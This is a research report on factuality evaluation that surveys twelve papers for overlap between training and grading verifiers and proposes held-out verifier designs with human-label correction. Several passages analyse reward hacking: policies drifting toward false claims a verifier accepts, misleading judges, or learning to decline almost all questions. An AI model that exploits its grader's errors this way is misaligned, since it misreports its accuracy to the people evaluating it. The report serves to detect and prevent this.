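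The low false acceptance rate suggests that VeriScore reads its evidence well, but doesn't show that the evidence is right. The annotators saw the same search results as VeriScore and were told not to use their own knowledge or search further. If a web page wrongly gave Bergen as Halla Brenning's birthplace, VeriScore and both annotators would accept the claim. The estimate also leaves out claims the annotators disagreed on, which are probably the hardest for a verifier to judge.

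To test for circularity, we need to know whether *f* rises in a policy trained against VeriScore. FactGRPO is the only such policy in the audit, and the published figures pool its 50 claims with the rest. If FactGRPO made a sixth of the 57 unsupported claims, its share would be about 10. If training had raised *f* from 7% to 30% for this policy alone, VeriScore would have accepted about three of those 10 claims instead of one, and the pooled figures would hardly have changed.

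## How often do published results rely on the same or a related verifier?

No published survey appears to count how often factuality papers use the same verifier for training and grading. The closest is an appendix by Amatya and colleagues, which lists the training signals and test metrics of the five methods they reproduced but does not classify how the signals and metrics overlap.

The count below covers twelve papers from 2023 to 2026. Five introduced the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced. The other seven also report training a language model on automatic factuality verdicts and describe how the model was graded. Two of the seven appear for the first time in this report. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with long answers, and *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with short ones.

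This is a convenience sample, and it probably overrepresents papers with a second verifier or a human check, because those are the most useful to study. It also contains no system cards, the reports that large developers publish about their own models, so it provides no evidence of how those developers grade factuality.

### Nine papers on long answers

Nine of the twelve papers train models to write long answers or summaries. The table classifies the overlap for each paper's headline factuality result, using the four classes introduced earlier. "Shared parts" means that the training and test methods differ but have at least one part in common. The evidence column gives the training source first and the test source second.

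| Paper | Training verifier | Headline verifier | Evidence | Overlap | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | FActScore | FActScore | Wikipedia / Wikipedia | identical | human annotators, GPT-4 error counts |
| Roit and colleagues, 2023 | entailment classifier | the same classifier | source article / source article | identical | human raters |
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | their own claim splitter and a Llama checker | FActScore | Wikipedia / Wikipedia | shared parts | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 win rate |
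| *FactAlign*, 2024 | SAFE procedure | SAFE procedure | Wikipedia / passages found by the ColBERT retriever | same method or identical | FActScore on biographies |
| Gu and colleagues, 2025 | ANAH-v2 | ANAH-v2 | reference documents / reference documents | identical | FActScore |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025 | contradiction check on the whole answer | claim-by-claim check by GPT-4.1 models | retrieved documents / other passages | shared parts | win rates |
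| Li and colleagues, 2025 | reward models trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | FActScore and VeriScore, run on Qwen2.5-72B | Wikipedia / mainly Wikipedia | shared parts | GPT-4.1 win rate |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | VeriScore on Llama-3.3-70B | original VeriScore | Google / Google | same method, different models | GPT-4o win rate |
| *Only Say What You Know*, 2026 | VeriScore | VeriScore on GPT-5 | unconfirmed | same method or identical | answer keys |

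In six of the nine papers, the verifier behind the headline result uses the same method as the training verifier. At least three of those six use the same verifier for both. The other three papers use a different method for the headline result, but that verifier shares at least one of the five parts with the training verifier. Even if the nine papers were a random sample, the true share of papers that reuse the method could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

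The overlap has not clearly become less common. Three of the four papers from 2023–2024 grade their headline result with the verification method used in training, as do three of the five from 2025–2026. The later papers more often grade with different language models from those used in training. Chen and colleagues do this, as do Chen, Asai and colleagues, but none of the four earlier papers clearly does.

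Human checks, by contrast, have become less common. Two of the four earlier papers had people check the trained model's output, but none of the five later ones appears to. With so few papers this could be chance, since two papers picked at random from the nine would both be among the earlier four one time in six.

### Shared parts that are easy to miss

Lin and colleagues built their own reward model for FLAME instead of using FActScore. A fine-tuned Llama-2 7B splits an answer into claims. A retriever then finds ten Wikipedia passages, using the user's instruction as the query, so every claim in an answer is checked against the same ten passages. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, labels each claim true or false.

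The verifier that trained FLAME and the version of FActScore that graded it apparently use the same Llama model to check claims. Amatya and colleagues call the checker Inst-LLaMA in both roles. The two verifiers split claims differently and retrieve different passages. FActScore also has a second component, NPM, which may catch some of the Llama model's mistakes.

The paper's pilot study on biographies has complete overlap because FActScore both chose the preference pairs and measured the result, a rise from 37.9% to 41.6%. The pilot and the main experiment, taken separately, would put the paper in different classes.

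Lin and colleagues used human labels to test the reward model, not the policy. They took answers in which people had marked the errors, ranked them by the number of errors each version of the reward model found, and compared this ranking with the human one. The best version had a Kendall correlation of 0.34. If there are no ties, it put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers came from other language models, so the figure doesn't measure how the reward model's errors changed during training.

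### A reward without retrieval

The overlap is harder to see in Li and colleagues' method, KLCF, because no verifier retrieves evidence while the policy trains; the verification happens beforehand. The untrained model writes eight answers to each training question, and a smaller model extracts their claims. Qwen2.5-72B then compares each claim with passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

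The labels feed two parts of the reward. Supported claims become a checklist for each question, and the policy earns reward for covering the list without contradicting it. Supported and refuted claims also train a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory whether a new claim is true. During reinforcement learning, the earlier verdicts affect the policy only through the checklist and the truthfulness model. The policy also receives smaller rewards for format, length and general quality.

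Li and colleagues describe the reward as coming entirely from the model's internal knowledge and treat gains on FActScore and VeriScore as external confirmation. But Qwen2.5-72B also runs both evaluations, and the FActScore version searches the same copy of Wikipedia. If Qwen2.5-72B misread a passage about Halla Brenning's student years in Bergen as evidence of her birth there, the false birthplace could enter the checklist, and the evaluation would probably accept it too.

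The overlap is still incomplete. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B labeled about 693,000 claims, of which 80% were supported, 4% refuted and 17% lacking information. The truthfulness model did not train on the claims lacking information, which FActScore would normally count as unsupported because it has no third label. The truthfulness model's training therefore excluded over four-fifths of the claims that would fail under FActScore's rule. The reward model also reads no passages, so it can copy mistakes about particular passages only by memorizing them.

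GPT-4.1 is the only judge from outside the Qwen family. It compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, seeing each pair in both orders, and ranked them on factuality and comprehensiveness. The next table shows how its rankings varied with the reward used in training. LongFact and Factory are sets of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. The F1 scores come from VeriScore running on Qwen2.5-72B.

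| Reward | FActScore | LongFact F1@64 | LongFact win rate | Factory F1@64 | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.8% | 63.7% | | 26.2% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 69.5% | 95.0% | 24.8% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness (main model) | 61.2% | 73.3% | 94.6% | 30.9% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 68.5% | 36.8% | 29.6% | 15.3% |

Training helped the main model according to both GPT-4.1 and the Qwen-based scores, but the two give opposite results for the policy trained only for truthfulness. That policy has the highest FActScore in the table and beats the untrained model on both F1 scores, yet GPT-4.1 preferred the untrained model's answers on about 85% of the Factory prompts. On the same prompts, the policy trained only on the checklist won 81.5% of comparisons even though its F1 was lower than the untrained model's.

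A loss of detail does not obviously explain this. Under the Qwen-based VeriScore, the truthfulness-only policy's recall on Factory was 24.3%, slightly above the untrained model's 23.9%. GPT-4.1 may rank longer answers higher, or it may have penalized faults that Qwen2.5-72B does not. The win rate can't separate these explanations because GPT-4.1 gave a single ranking for factuality and comprehensiveness, based on the two answers alone, without checking each claim.

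Li and colleagues also compared these reward settings on the four benchmarks used for the main results. They call the main model's weighting optimal, so they apparently used the evaluation verifier's scores in choosing that weighting as well as in grading the model.

### Different overlap within one results table

A paper's own method and its baselines can overlap with the evaluation to different degrees. Li and colleagues trained one DPO baseline on pairs ranked by FActScore, using Qwen2.5-72B and the same Wikipedia copy as the evaluation. They trained another DPO policy on pairs ranked by the KLCF reward. From a starting FActScore of 48.7%, the FActScore-trained baseline reached 53.0% and the KLCF-trained policy reached 54.9%. If training with the same verifier as the evaluation gave a large advantage, the FActScore-trained baseline should have scored higher than the KLCF-trained policy.

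The order reversed with online reinforcement learning, where the policy rewarded with FActScore reached 57.6% and KLCF reached 55.7%. The FActScore policy also had higher precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia (64.7% against 59.7%), but lower precision on Factory (35.1% against 38.3%). On LongFact the two were within half a point. The four comparisons show no consistent advantage for training on the test's own verifier, though Qwen2.5-72B graded all of them and also supplied the labels for KLCF.

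Chen, Asai and colleagues' results table has a similar imbalance. As noted earlier, the evaluation's shared instructions may favor the policy rewarded with VeriScore. They may also favor the supervised and DPO baselines, which learned from VeriScore's verdicts too. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. The supervised baseline learned to imitate the answer with the highest share of correct claims. The DPO baseline learned from the two answers with the widest gap in that share, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%.

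### What the secondary checks can confirm

Most of the nine papers report at least one further measure of factuality, but some of these measures are more informative than others. *FactAlign* adds FActScore on biographies, but SAFE took its claim-extraction prompt from FActScore almost unchanged, so this check could miss errors in splitting text into claims. The FActScore results for Mask-DPO are more useful because its training verifier, ANAH-v2, judges sentences instead of atomic facts.

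The TruthfulQA results for FLAME come from a measure less closely related to the training verifier, which scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with reference answers that people wrote. Two of the policies started from the same supervised model, and only one of them also trained on the factuality pairs, so the pairs account for the differences between their results.

| Measure | Without factuality pairs | With factuality pairs |
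|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| FActScore, Alpaca-Fact | 43.9% | 48.7% |
| FActScore, FAVA | 55.0% | 58.9% |
| TruthfulQA, BLEU | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The policy that used the factuality pairs does better on all five measures, so the improvement is probably not just an artifact of the shared checker. But BLEU and ROUGE are rough measures of truth. Among FLAME's policies they often move in opposite directions, which Lin and colleagues attribute to answer length. They also can't show how much of the 1.6 to 4.8 point gain on FActScore is real, because their scales differ from FActScore's.

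Three groups (Chen and colleagues; Chen, Asai and colleagues; and Li and colleagues) rely on win rates for their other checks. A win rate can't confirm a gain in factual precision, since a judge may prefer an answer for its detail, style or organization.

### Short answers and shared graders

The remaining three papers train mainly on questions with reference answers. The table shows who or what decides whether an answer matches the reference.

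| Paper | Grader in training | Grader of the headline result | Other graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini with an answer key, plus FActScore for wrong answers | GPT-4o-mini with an answer key | word overlap on TruthfulQA |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | a language model with an answer key | Llama-3.3-70B with an answer key | Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | a reward model trained on matches with an answer key | answer key, for questions the model is estimated to know | a score that credits refusals |

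Wei and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the judge. Their method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents. Their main measure, a "truthfulness" score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

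| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 37.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 35.6 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5 | 39.7 | 33.2 |

At least two of these three judges differ from the model that supplied the training verdicts, whichever model that was. The gains measured by the three judges differ by less than 2 points, and the headline gain is the smallest. If the policy had learned to exploit one judge's biases, its gain should have been clearly larger under that judge. However, all three judges use the same answer key, so any mistake in the key would affect them all in the same way.

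TruthRL's evaluation has another kind of overlap, which changing the judge can't remove. The average reward over a set of questions is the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, which is also the truthfulness score, so the policy is trained on the same formula used to rank it. This favors TruthRL over baselines with other goals, although the score isn't inflated, because it still describes real behavior.

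Wei and colleagues' results show how much the scoring formula matters. A version trained with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else answered 60.3% of questions correctly, compared with 56.6% for the main version. Its truthfulness score was still much lower, at 20.8 against 37.2, because it was wrong on 39.5% of questions rather than 19.4%. Which version a user would choose depends on whether they care more about getting correct answers or avoiding errors.

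Most of the main version's gain came from avoiding errors. Its wrong answers fell by 24.1 points, while correct answers rose by 7.8 and refusals by 16.3. The gain here depends far more on how refusals are scored than on which judge is used. When Wei and colleagues recalculated it, the gain was 23.7 instead of 31.9 with each refusal scored as minus half a point, and 40.0 with each scored as plus half a point.

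The choice of grader also affects training when there is an answer key. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a simple rule-based one, the policy's truthfulness score fell to −3.6, with 3.6% of responses wrong. These figures imply that the policy got almost nothing right and declined about 96% of the questions.

Too many false rejections could cause this collapse. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability *p*, and the grader marks a share *s* of correct answers as correct but never accepts wrong ones. The average reward is then 2*ps* − 1 for answering and 0 for declining. With a perfect grader, answering is better on average when *p* is above 50%. If the grader misses 40% of correct answers because their wording differs from the key, *p* must exceed 83%. If it misses half or more, answering is never better than declining on average.

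Dong and colleagues' method, FAITH, uses a different component in both training and testing, an estimate of whether the model knows the answer to each question. The estimate also affects the headline measure, which Amatya and colleagues describe as precision over the questions that the estimator classifies as known. In their reproduction, the estimator classified 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. A policy could therefore score higher with the same answers if the estimator excluded more of the questions the policy gets wrong.

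KnowRL is the clearest case of a shared grader, although, as noted earlier, the sharing does not explain its published gain.

Amatya and colleagues' common benchmark gives some idea of how much the choice of grader matters when questions have reference answers. They regraded every method's short answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, no method's accuracy moved by more than 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, where answers are less clear-cut, the new grader changed up to a third of a model's labels and raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 points. FactGRPO trailed the untrained model by a similar margin under both graders, 18.5 points with GPT-4o and 17.2 with gpt-oss-120b.

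### Can readers check the overlap?

A paper can name its verifiers without giving readers enough information to compare them. Amatya and colleagues looked for the code, data, models and reward systems behind the five methods they reproduced. Lin and colleagues had released neither code nor reward models for FLAME. The other four teams had released code, but each team's code differed in some way from its paper or original experiment. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about the discrepancies, and only the FAITH team had replied by the time the reproduction paper was published.

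The KnowRL paper describes a verifier that checks the facts in the model's reasoning, but in the released code, the part of the reward based on FActScore receives that reasoning without its opening tag. In Amatya and colleagues' runs, this cut the number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response, and two-fifths of responses produced no facts for the verifier to check. It is unknown whether the published model was trained with the same fault.

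Verifiers with the same model name can also differ. KnowRL's judge is a commercial model that its provider can update, so "GPT-4o-mini" may refer to one version during training and another during a later test. The judge that compared FLAME's answers is a model its provider has already retired. Readers need the model versions, prompts and retrieved evidence from both training and testing to establish the overlap exactly.

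## How should a held-out verifier evaluation be designed?

A held-out verifier has to stay outside every training decision and make different mistakes from the training verifier. It will still have errors of its own, so a sound design also includes a small human check. The steps, in order, are:

1. Before training, choose the held-out verifier and write down its model version, prompts, evidence source and rules.
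2. Keep its scores out of the reward, the tuning, the decision when to stop and the choice of checkpoint.
3. Give it a different evidence source and claim extractor from the training verifier, as well as a different language model.
4. Use both verifiers to score the untrained and trained models' answers to the same new prompts.
5. Have people check a random sample of each model's answers, and use their labels to correct the automatic scores.
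6. Report both gains and their difference with a paired interval, along with claim counts, refusals and relevance.

### Fixing the rules before training

A precision score depends on rules that can look minor, such as how to count claims that the evidence doesn't settle. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers. Three annotators compared each claim with web pages. Their combined labels were "supported" for 929 claims and "refuted" for 250, and the pages did not settle another 559. Precision is 53% if the unsettled claims count as failures and 79% if they are left out. A team that picks the rule after seeing its results can pick the one that gives the larger gain.

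The date of the search matters too, because the answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions can change over time. Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a reference date to each judgment. They also limited evidence in advance to a list of 1,397 web domains, which leaves out two fact-checking sites, and showed every annotator the same saved pages. Researchers can take the same precautions with a held-out verifier. They should run the searches for both models in the same period and save the retrieved pages. Otherwise, changes in the search engine could be mistaken for an effect of training.

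The held-out verifier may need tuning, for example in the wording of its prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises tuning it on human-labeled data that is not used in the final evaluation. Adjusting the prompt after reading even a few disagreements with the human labels counts as contamination, because the verifier will then agree with those labels better than with new ones.

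### How checkpoint selection brings the overlap back

Suppose researchers train a model with rewards from one verifier, use a second verifier to score 20 checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), and publish the checkpoint with the highest score. The second verifier is no longer held out because the researchers used its scores to choose the model, even though they never used them as rewards.

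Some of the resulting error is due to chance. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this part of the error.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the effect of a verifier's persistent errors. Suppose the second verifier accepts 90% of the true claims from each of two checkpoints. One checkpoint has a true precision of 62%, and the verifier accepts 10% of its false claims. The other has a true precision of 60%, but has drifted towards false claims that the verifier accepts 25% of the time. The first scores 59.6% and the other 64.0%, so the researchers publish the less accurate checkpoint. That checkpoint would also score higher on new prompts, because the verifier would make the same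 errors.

Using the held-out verifier to pick one of 20 checkpoints optimises for its score, though much more weakly than thousands of training updates would. Using it to stop training early, set the weights in the reward or decide which of several methods to present also optimises for its score.

To avoid choosing a checkpoint with the held-out verifier, researchers can fix the number of training steps in advance, or choose with the training verifier or a third verifier kept for development. The training verifier may pick a checkpoint that has exploited it heavily, but the held-out score will then show the damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, so that readers can see how much the selection contributed.

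### Changing more than the model

The evidence source is probably the most important part to change if two verifiers share it. A verifier that reads whole pages from an encyclopedia or archive won't repeat a mistake that comes from a misleading search snippet, but it may make other mistakes. Niwa and colleagues found that language models judged claims less accurately when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer page or among several pages. Researchers therefore need to measure the new verifier's error rates rather than assume it is better.

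Using a different model as the grader is easier, but that model can still be related to the training judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on verdicts from Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B and graded them with GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied no rewards. For the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B, the grader and the training judge belong to the same model family.

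A panel of judges from several developers reduces this problem to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and the panel accepts a claim only if both do. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 4% of false claims. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between the judges' errors. With that correlation, the two-judge panel would accept 13% of false claims. It would also reject more true claims than either judge alone.

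Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independence than mixing judges from different developers. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, which would lower the panel's false acceptance rate to 5% if both judges were equally accurate, but the small judges were less accurate. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right for 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On a safety test, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

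A panel may not beat its best member. In Kohli's study of nine judges, the panel beat the best single judge on one of three datasets, by 0.2 points, and lost on another by 6.5 points. On the dataset where the panel won, its unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Even with access to the correct answers, more elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. A panel still offers some protection to a team that has no human labels and so can't tell which judge is best.

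Adding judges to a panel also doesn't increase the sample size. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once. For factuality, each prompt should count once, however many judges read the answer.

Liu and colleagues found that a policy can also learn to mislead judges that took no part in its training, which is another reason to include human judges.

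### Two gains and the gap between them

Once both verifiers have scored both models, every prompt has four precision scores. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the training verifier's scores for the untrained and trained models, and *h*₀ and *h*₁ the held-out verifier's. The gap between the two gains is

gap = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) − (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

averaged over the prompts. To get a confidence interval, researchers can draw prompts at random with replacement, keep each prompt's four scores together, and recompute the gap several thousand times. Keeping the scores together matters because some people are much easier to write about than others, and this variation largely cancels within a prompt. If the gap for a single prompt has a standard deviation of 25 points, 300 prompts give a 95% margin of ±2.8 points.

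The gap between the gains measured by the training verifier and the held-out verifier can differ from the amount by which the training verifier overstates the true gain. In the worked example, true precision rose from 50% to 60%, but the training verifier measured a gain of 16.2 points. A held-out verifier that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, both before and after training, would measure a gain of 8.0 points. The gap is 8.2 points but the inflation is only 6.2, because the held-out verifier shrinks every gain by a fifth. Only human labels can show how much of a gap comes from this shrinkage.

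Alongside precision, the evaluation should also report the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, which show whether a policy became more accurate or just wrote less. It should include the share of prompts the policy declined, because FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. In the original test by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT fewer than 1%. As with KnowRL, a score can rise just because the policy declines more often. Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered removes this effect.

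Niwa and colleagues offer a simple scheme for classifying claims by relevance. Their annotators judged that 25% of claims directly answered the question, 65% gave related information and 9% were irrelevant. An overall precision score therefore mostly reflects the related information. All six language models that the researchers tested as verifiers were less accurate on the direct answers than on the related information. Reporting precision separately for the direct answers would show whether a gain extends to them.

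### Correcting a large automatic score with a small human sample

People can check only a small part of what a verifier can score, but their labels can correct the rest. In prediction-powered inference, annotators label a random sample of the claims that the verifier has also scored. Researchers then calculate

corrected precision = *V*(all) + [*H*(sample) − *V*(sample)]

where *V* is the share of claims that the verifier accepts and *H* is the share that the annotators accept. The bracket estimates the verifier's average error. If the sample is random, the corrected score equals the human score on average, however biased the verifier is.

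The next table applies this to the training verifier in the worked example, leaving out sampling error.

| | Untrained model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, all claims | 55.0% | 71.2% | 16.2 points |
| Human minus verifier, sample | −5.0 | −11.2 | |
| Corrected precision | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |

Each model needs its own labeled sample. If researchers pooled the two samples and applied the average correction of −8.1 points to both models, the corrected scores would be 46.9% and 63.1%, but the gain would still be 16.2 points, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change their difference. Labeling only the untrained model's answers would fail for the same reason.

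A refined version, called PPI++, gives the verifier a weight λ:

corrected precision = *H*(sample) + λ · [*V*(all) − *V*(sample)]

This formula is the same as the first when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The software picks the λ that makes the estimate least variable, so a poor verifier has little influence. The earlier correction based on error rates divides by *s* − *f*, so it becomes unstable when a verifier can barely tell true claims from false ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, worked out the conditions under which prediction-powered estimates vary less than those based on error rates.

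Fiedler tried PPI++ on two models that the judges had ranked in the wrong order on biology. With a separate sample for each model, it restored the right order but estimated the difference at 13 to 15 points, when the true difference was 4.8. On math questions, where the judges were better, the true difference was 0.3 points. The stronger model scored about 4 points lower than the other on the raw verdicts, and less than 1 point lower with PPI++. When a judge is as poor as it was in biology, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favorable result.

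The correction depends on how researchers draw the sample. They should pick prompts at random and have annotators check both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the verifier decided. A sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, like the one Amatya and colleagues used, needs reweighting to match the real proportions. Annotators should also look for evidence themselves, so that their labels can correct for misleading sources as well as misreadings.

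Claims from one answer are not independent, so the answer should be the unit of analysis. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar problem in search, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. For factual precision, the simplest approach is to calculate each sampled answer's precision twice, once from human labels and once from the verifier's, and then average each over answers.

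The correction is needed even when a verifier agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated biased judges comparing equally good systems. In one simulation, a test on the raw verdicts found a false difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even though the judge's Cohen's kappa with human raters was 0.81.

In another of Arawjo's simulations, a judge that favored long answers hid a real improvement. A plainer writing style raised quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened the answers, and the judge's scores showed a change of −0.08. Adding human labels for 15 of the 60 answers in each style moved the estimate to 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

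### How many human labels are enough?

Suppose the trained model's true precision is 70% and the untrained model's is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this number of independent claims from each model:

*n* = [1.96·√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84·√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is 0.60, *p*₁ is 0.70 and *p̄* is their average, 0.65. The result is 356 claims.

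Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that has learned a lot about a person gets most of the details right. With *m* claims per answer and a correlation of *r* between them, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*. For 20 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, which raises the total to 1,709 claims, or 86 answers per model. At the 2023 price of $4 per answer, checking both models costs about $690.

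The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. At 0.1 the check would need 52 answers per model, and at 0.4 it would need 154. Using the same prompts for both models lowers the number from 86 to about 60 if the two models' precision on a prompt has a correlation of 0.3.

Detecting larger gains takes far fewer labels. Chen and colleagues reported a rise in precision from 45% to 68% under VeriScore. For a true gain of that size, the formula gives 18 answers per model. Arawjo recommends labeling at least 30 items per condition, because the statistics become unreliable with very small samples. Labeling 30 answers from each model would cost $240 at the 2023 price.

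Measuring how much a verifier inflates a gain takes more labels than confirming the gain. In the worked example, the training verifier overstates the gain by 6.2 points. Detecting this with 80% power requires about 700 independent claims per model, roughly twice as many as are needed to detect the 10-point gain in the calculation above. With the same clustering, that comes to about 170 answers per model and $1,350 in total. A smaller study can show that training helped, but may not show whether the verifier overstated the gain or by how much.

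### Do human checks cost too much?

At the $4 price that Chen and colleagues cited, human labels are too expensive to use as a training reward. Checking the finished model requires labeling far fewer answers, so cost is a much weaker reason to avoid human labels there.

However, $4 may be too low for claims that need a web search. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies with 26 to 41 facts each, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. Those freelancers could check most facts against one Wikipedia article. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had up to ten web pages to consult for each claim and took three minutes on average. The professional annotation company charged $2.50 per judgment, or $7.50 per claim with three annotators.

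Pay rates also differ. The crowdworkers in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) earned $7.50 an hour, and three of them judged each item. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that professional annotators earned $25 an hour to label an earlier hallucination dataset, with two annotators per response.

The table shows the cost, at these prices, of checking 172 answers with 20 claims each. The two rows that use hourly rates assume three minutes per claim and exclude platform fees.

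| Price | One annotator per claim | Several annotators per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $4 per answer (2023) | $688 | |
| Crowdworkers, $7.50 an hour | $1,290 | $3,870 (three) |
| Professionals, $25 an hour | $4,300 | $8,600 (two) |
| Annotation company, $2.50 per judgment | $8,600 | $25,800 (three) |

The objection is partly valid for a small research group at the top of this range. But the highest figure comes from labeling every claim three times, which is inefficient when the claims in an answer are correlated. Checking five random claims per answer instead of 20 would require 129 answers per model but only 1,290 claims in total. With one annotator per claim, at $2.50 per claim, this would cost $3,225. The actual saving may be smaller, because annotators also spend time reading the question and the answer.

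Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels further. Arawjo gives a formula for how many purely human labels a corrected sample is worth:

effective labels = *n* / [1 − *ρ*²·(1 − *n*/*N*)]

where *n* is the number of human-labeled items, *N* is the number the verifier scored, and *ρ* is the correlation between human and verifier labels. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.5, and advises against using a judge whose *ρ*² is below 0.2.

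In the worked example, the training verifier's *ρ*² falls from 0.49 on the untrained model's claims to 0.32 on the trained model's, because training changed its errors. The held-out verifier's *ρ*² is about 0.63 for both models. When *N* is very large, matching 712 human labels used without a verifier takes 423 human labels if they correct the training verifier and 260 if they correct the held-out one. If the claims cluster in the same way, using the held-out verifier would cut the cost of the check from $3,225 to about $1,200.

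A saving this large requires a verifier that is clearly more accurate than the policy. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

### Keeping the standard metric

Many researchers grade with VeriScore or FActScore because earlier papers did, and results do need to be comparable across papers. Gupta and Joshi note that the same training method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. If every team replaced the common verifier with its own held-out one, readers could not compare methods.

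Reporting the standard score beside a held-out score avoids this problem. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions and predict how a judge would rate its answers. GPT-5.4 was both the training judge and the main evaluator, but they also had two other judges score the outputs, and the gains persisted. This adds little work, because the answers already exist and only need grading again.

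The standard score is also less comparable across policies than it appears. If one team trains with VeriScore and another trains with an answer key, VeriScore's false acceptance rate may have risen for the first team's policy and stayed the same for the second's. Its scores would then be biased toward the first policy, even if both teams ran the same version. A held-out score makes the comparison fairer.

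No verifier is likely to stay held out forever. If researchers adopt a common one, they will start to choose methods that score well on it, and some will train against it. Human labels are less prone to this problem because each study can collect new ones for its own models' answers.

### What to report about the grader

Three of the 2026 papers have reporting checklists that include information about the grader's errors on the outputs under study. Gupta and Joshi want papers to identify the evaluation grader separately from the training verifier and to report false acceptance and false rejection rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. To justify measuring twice, they cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Their survey mostly covers math and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used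 a Qwen model. The same measurements are possible for claims in long answers.

Fiedler's list covers comparisons between two models. A paper should report the judge's *s*, *f* and *s* − *f* for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in *s* − *f* between them. It should also report whether its scores are raw or corrected, and which sources of randomness its intervals account for.

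Arawjo adds details that readers need to judge the human sample: how the researchers chose the items, who labeled them, how often the annotators agreed and how many effective labels the correction produced. Under the checklist, researchers also report the judge's exact version, prompt and settings.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend releasing the verdicts and code. For a factuality study, the release should include the answers, extracted claims and retrieved passages. Other researchers could then grade the same answers with a new verifier, even after a provider has withdrawn the original one.
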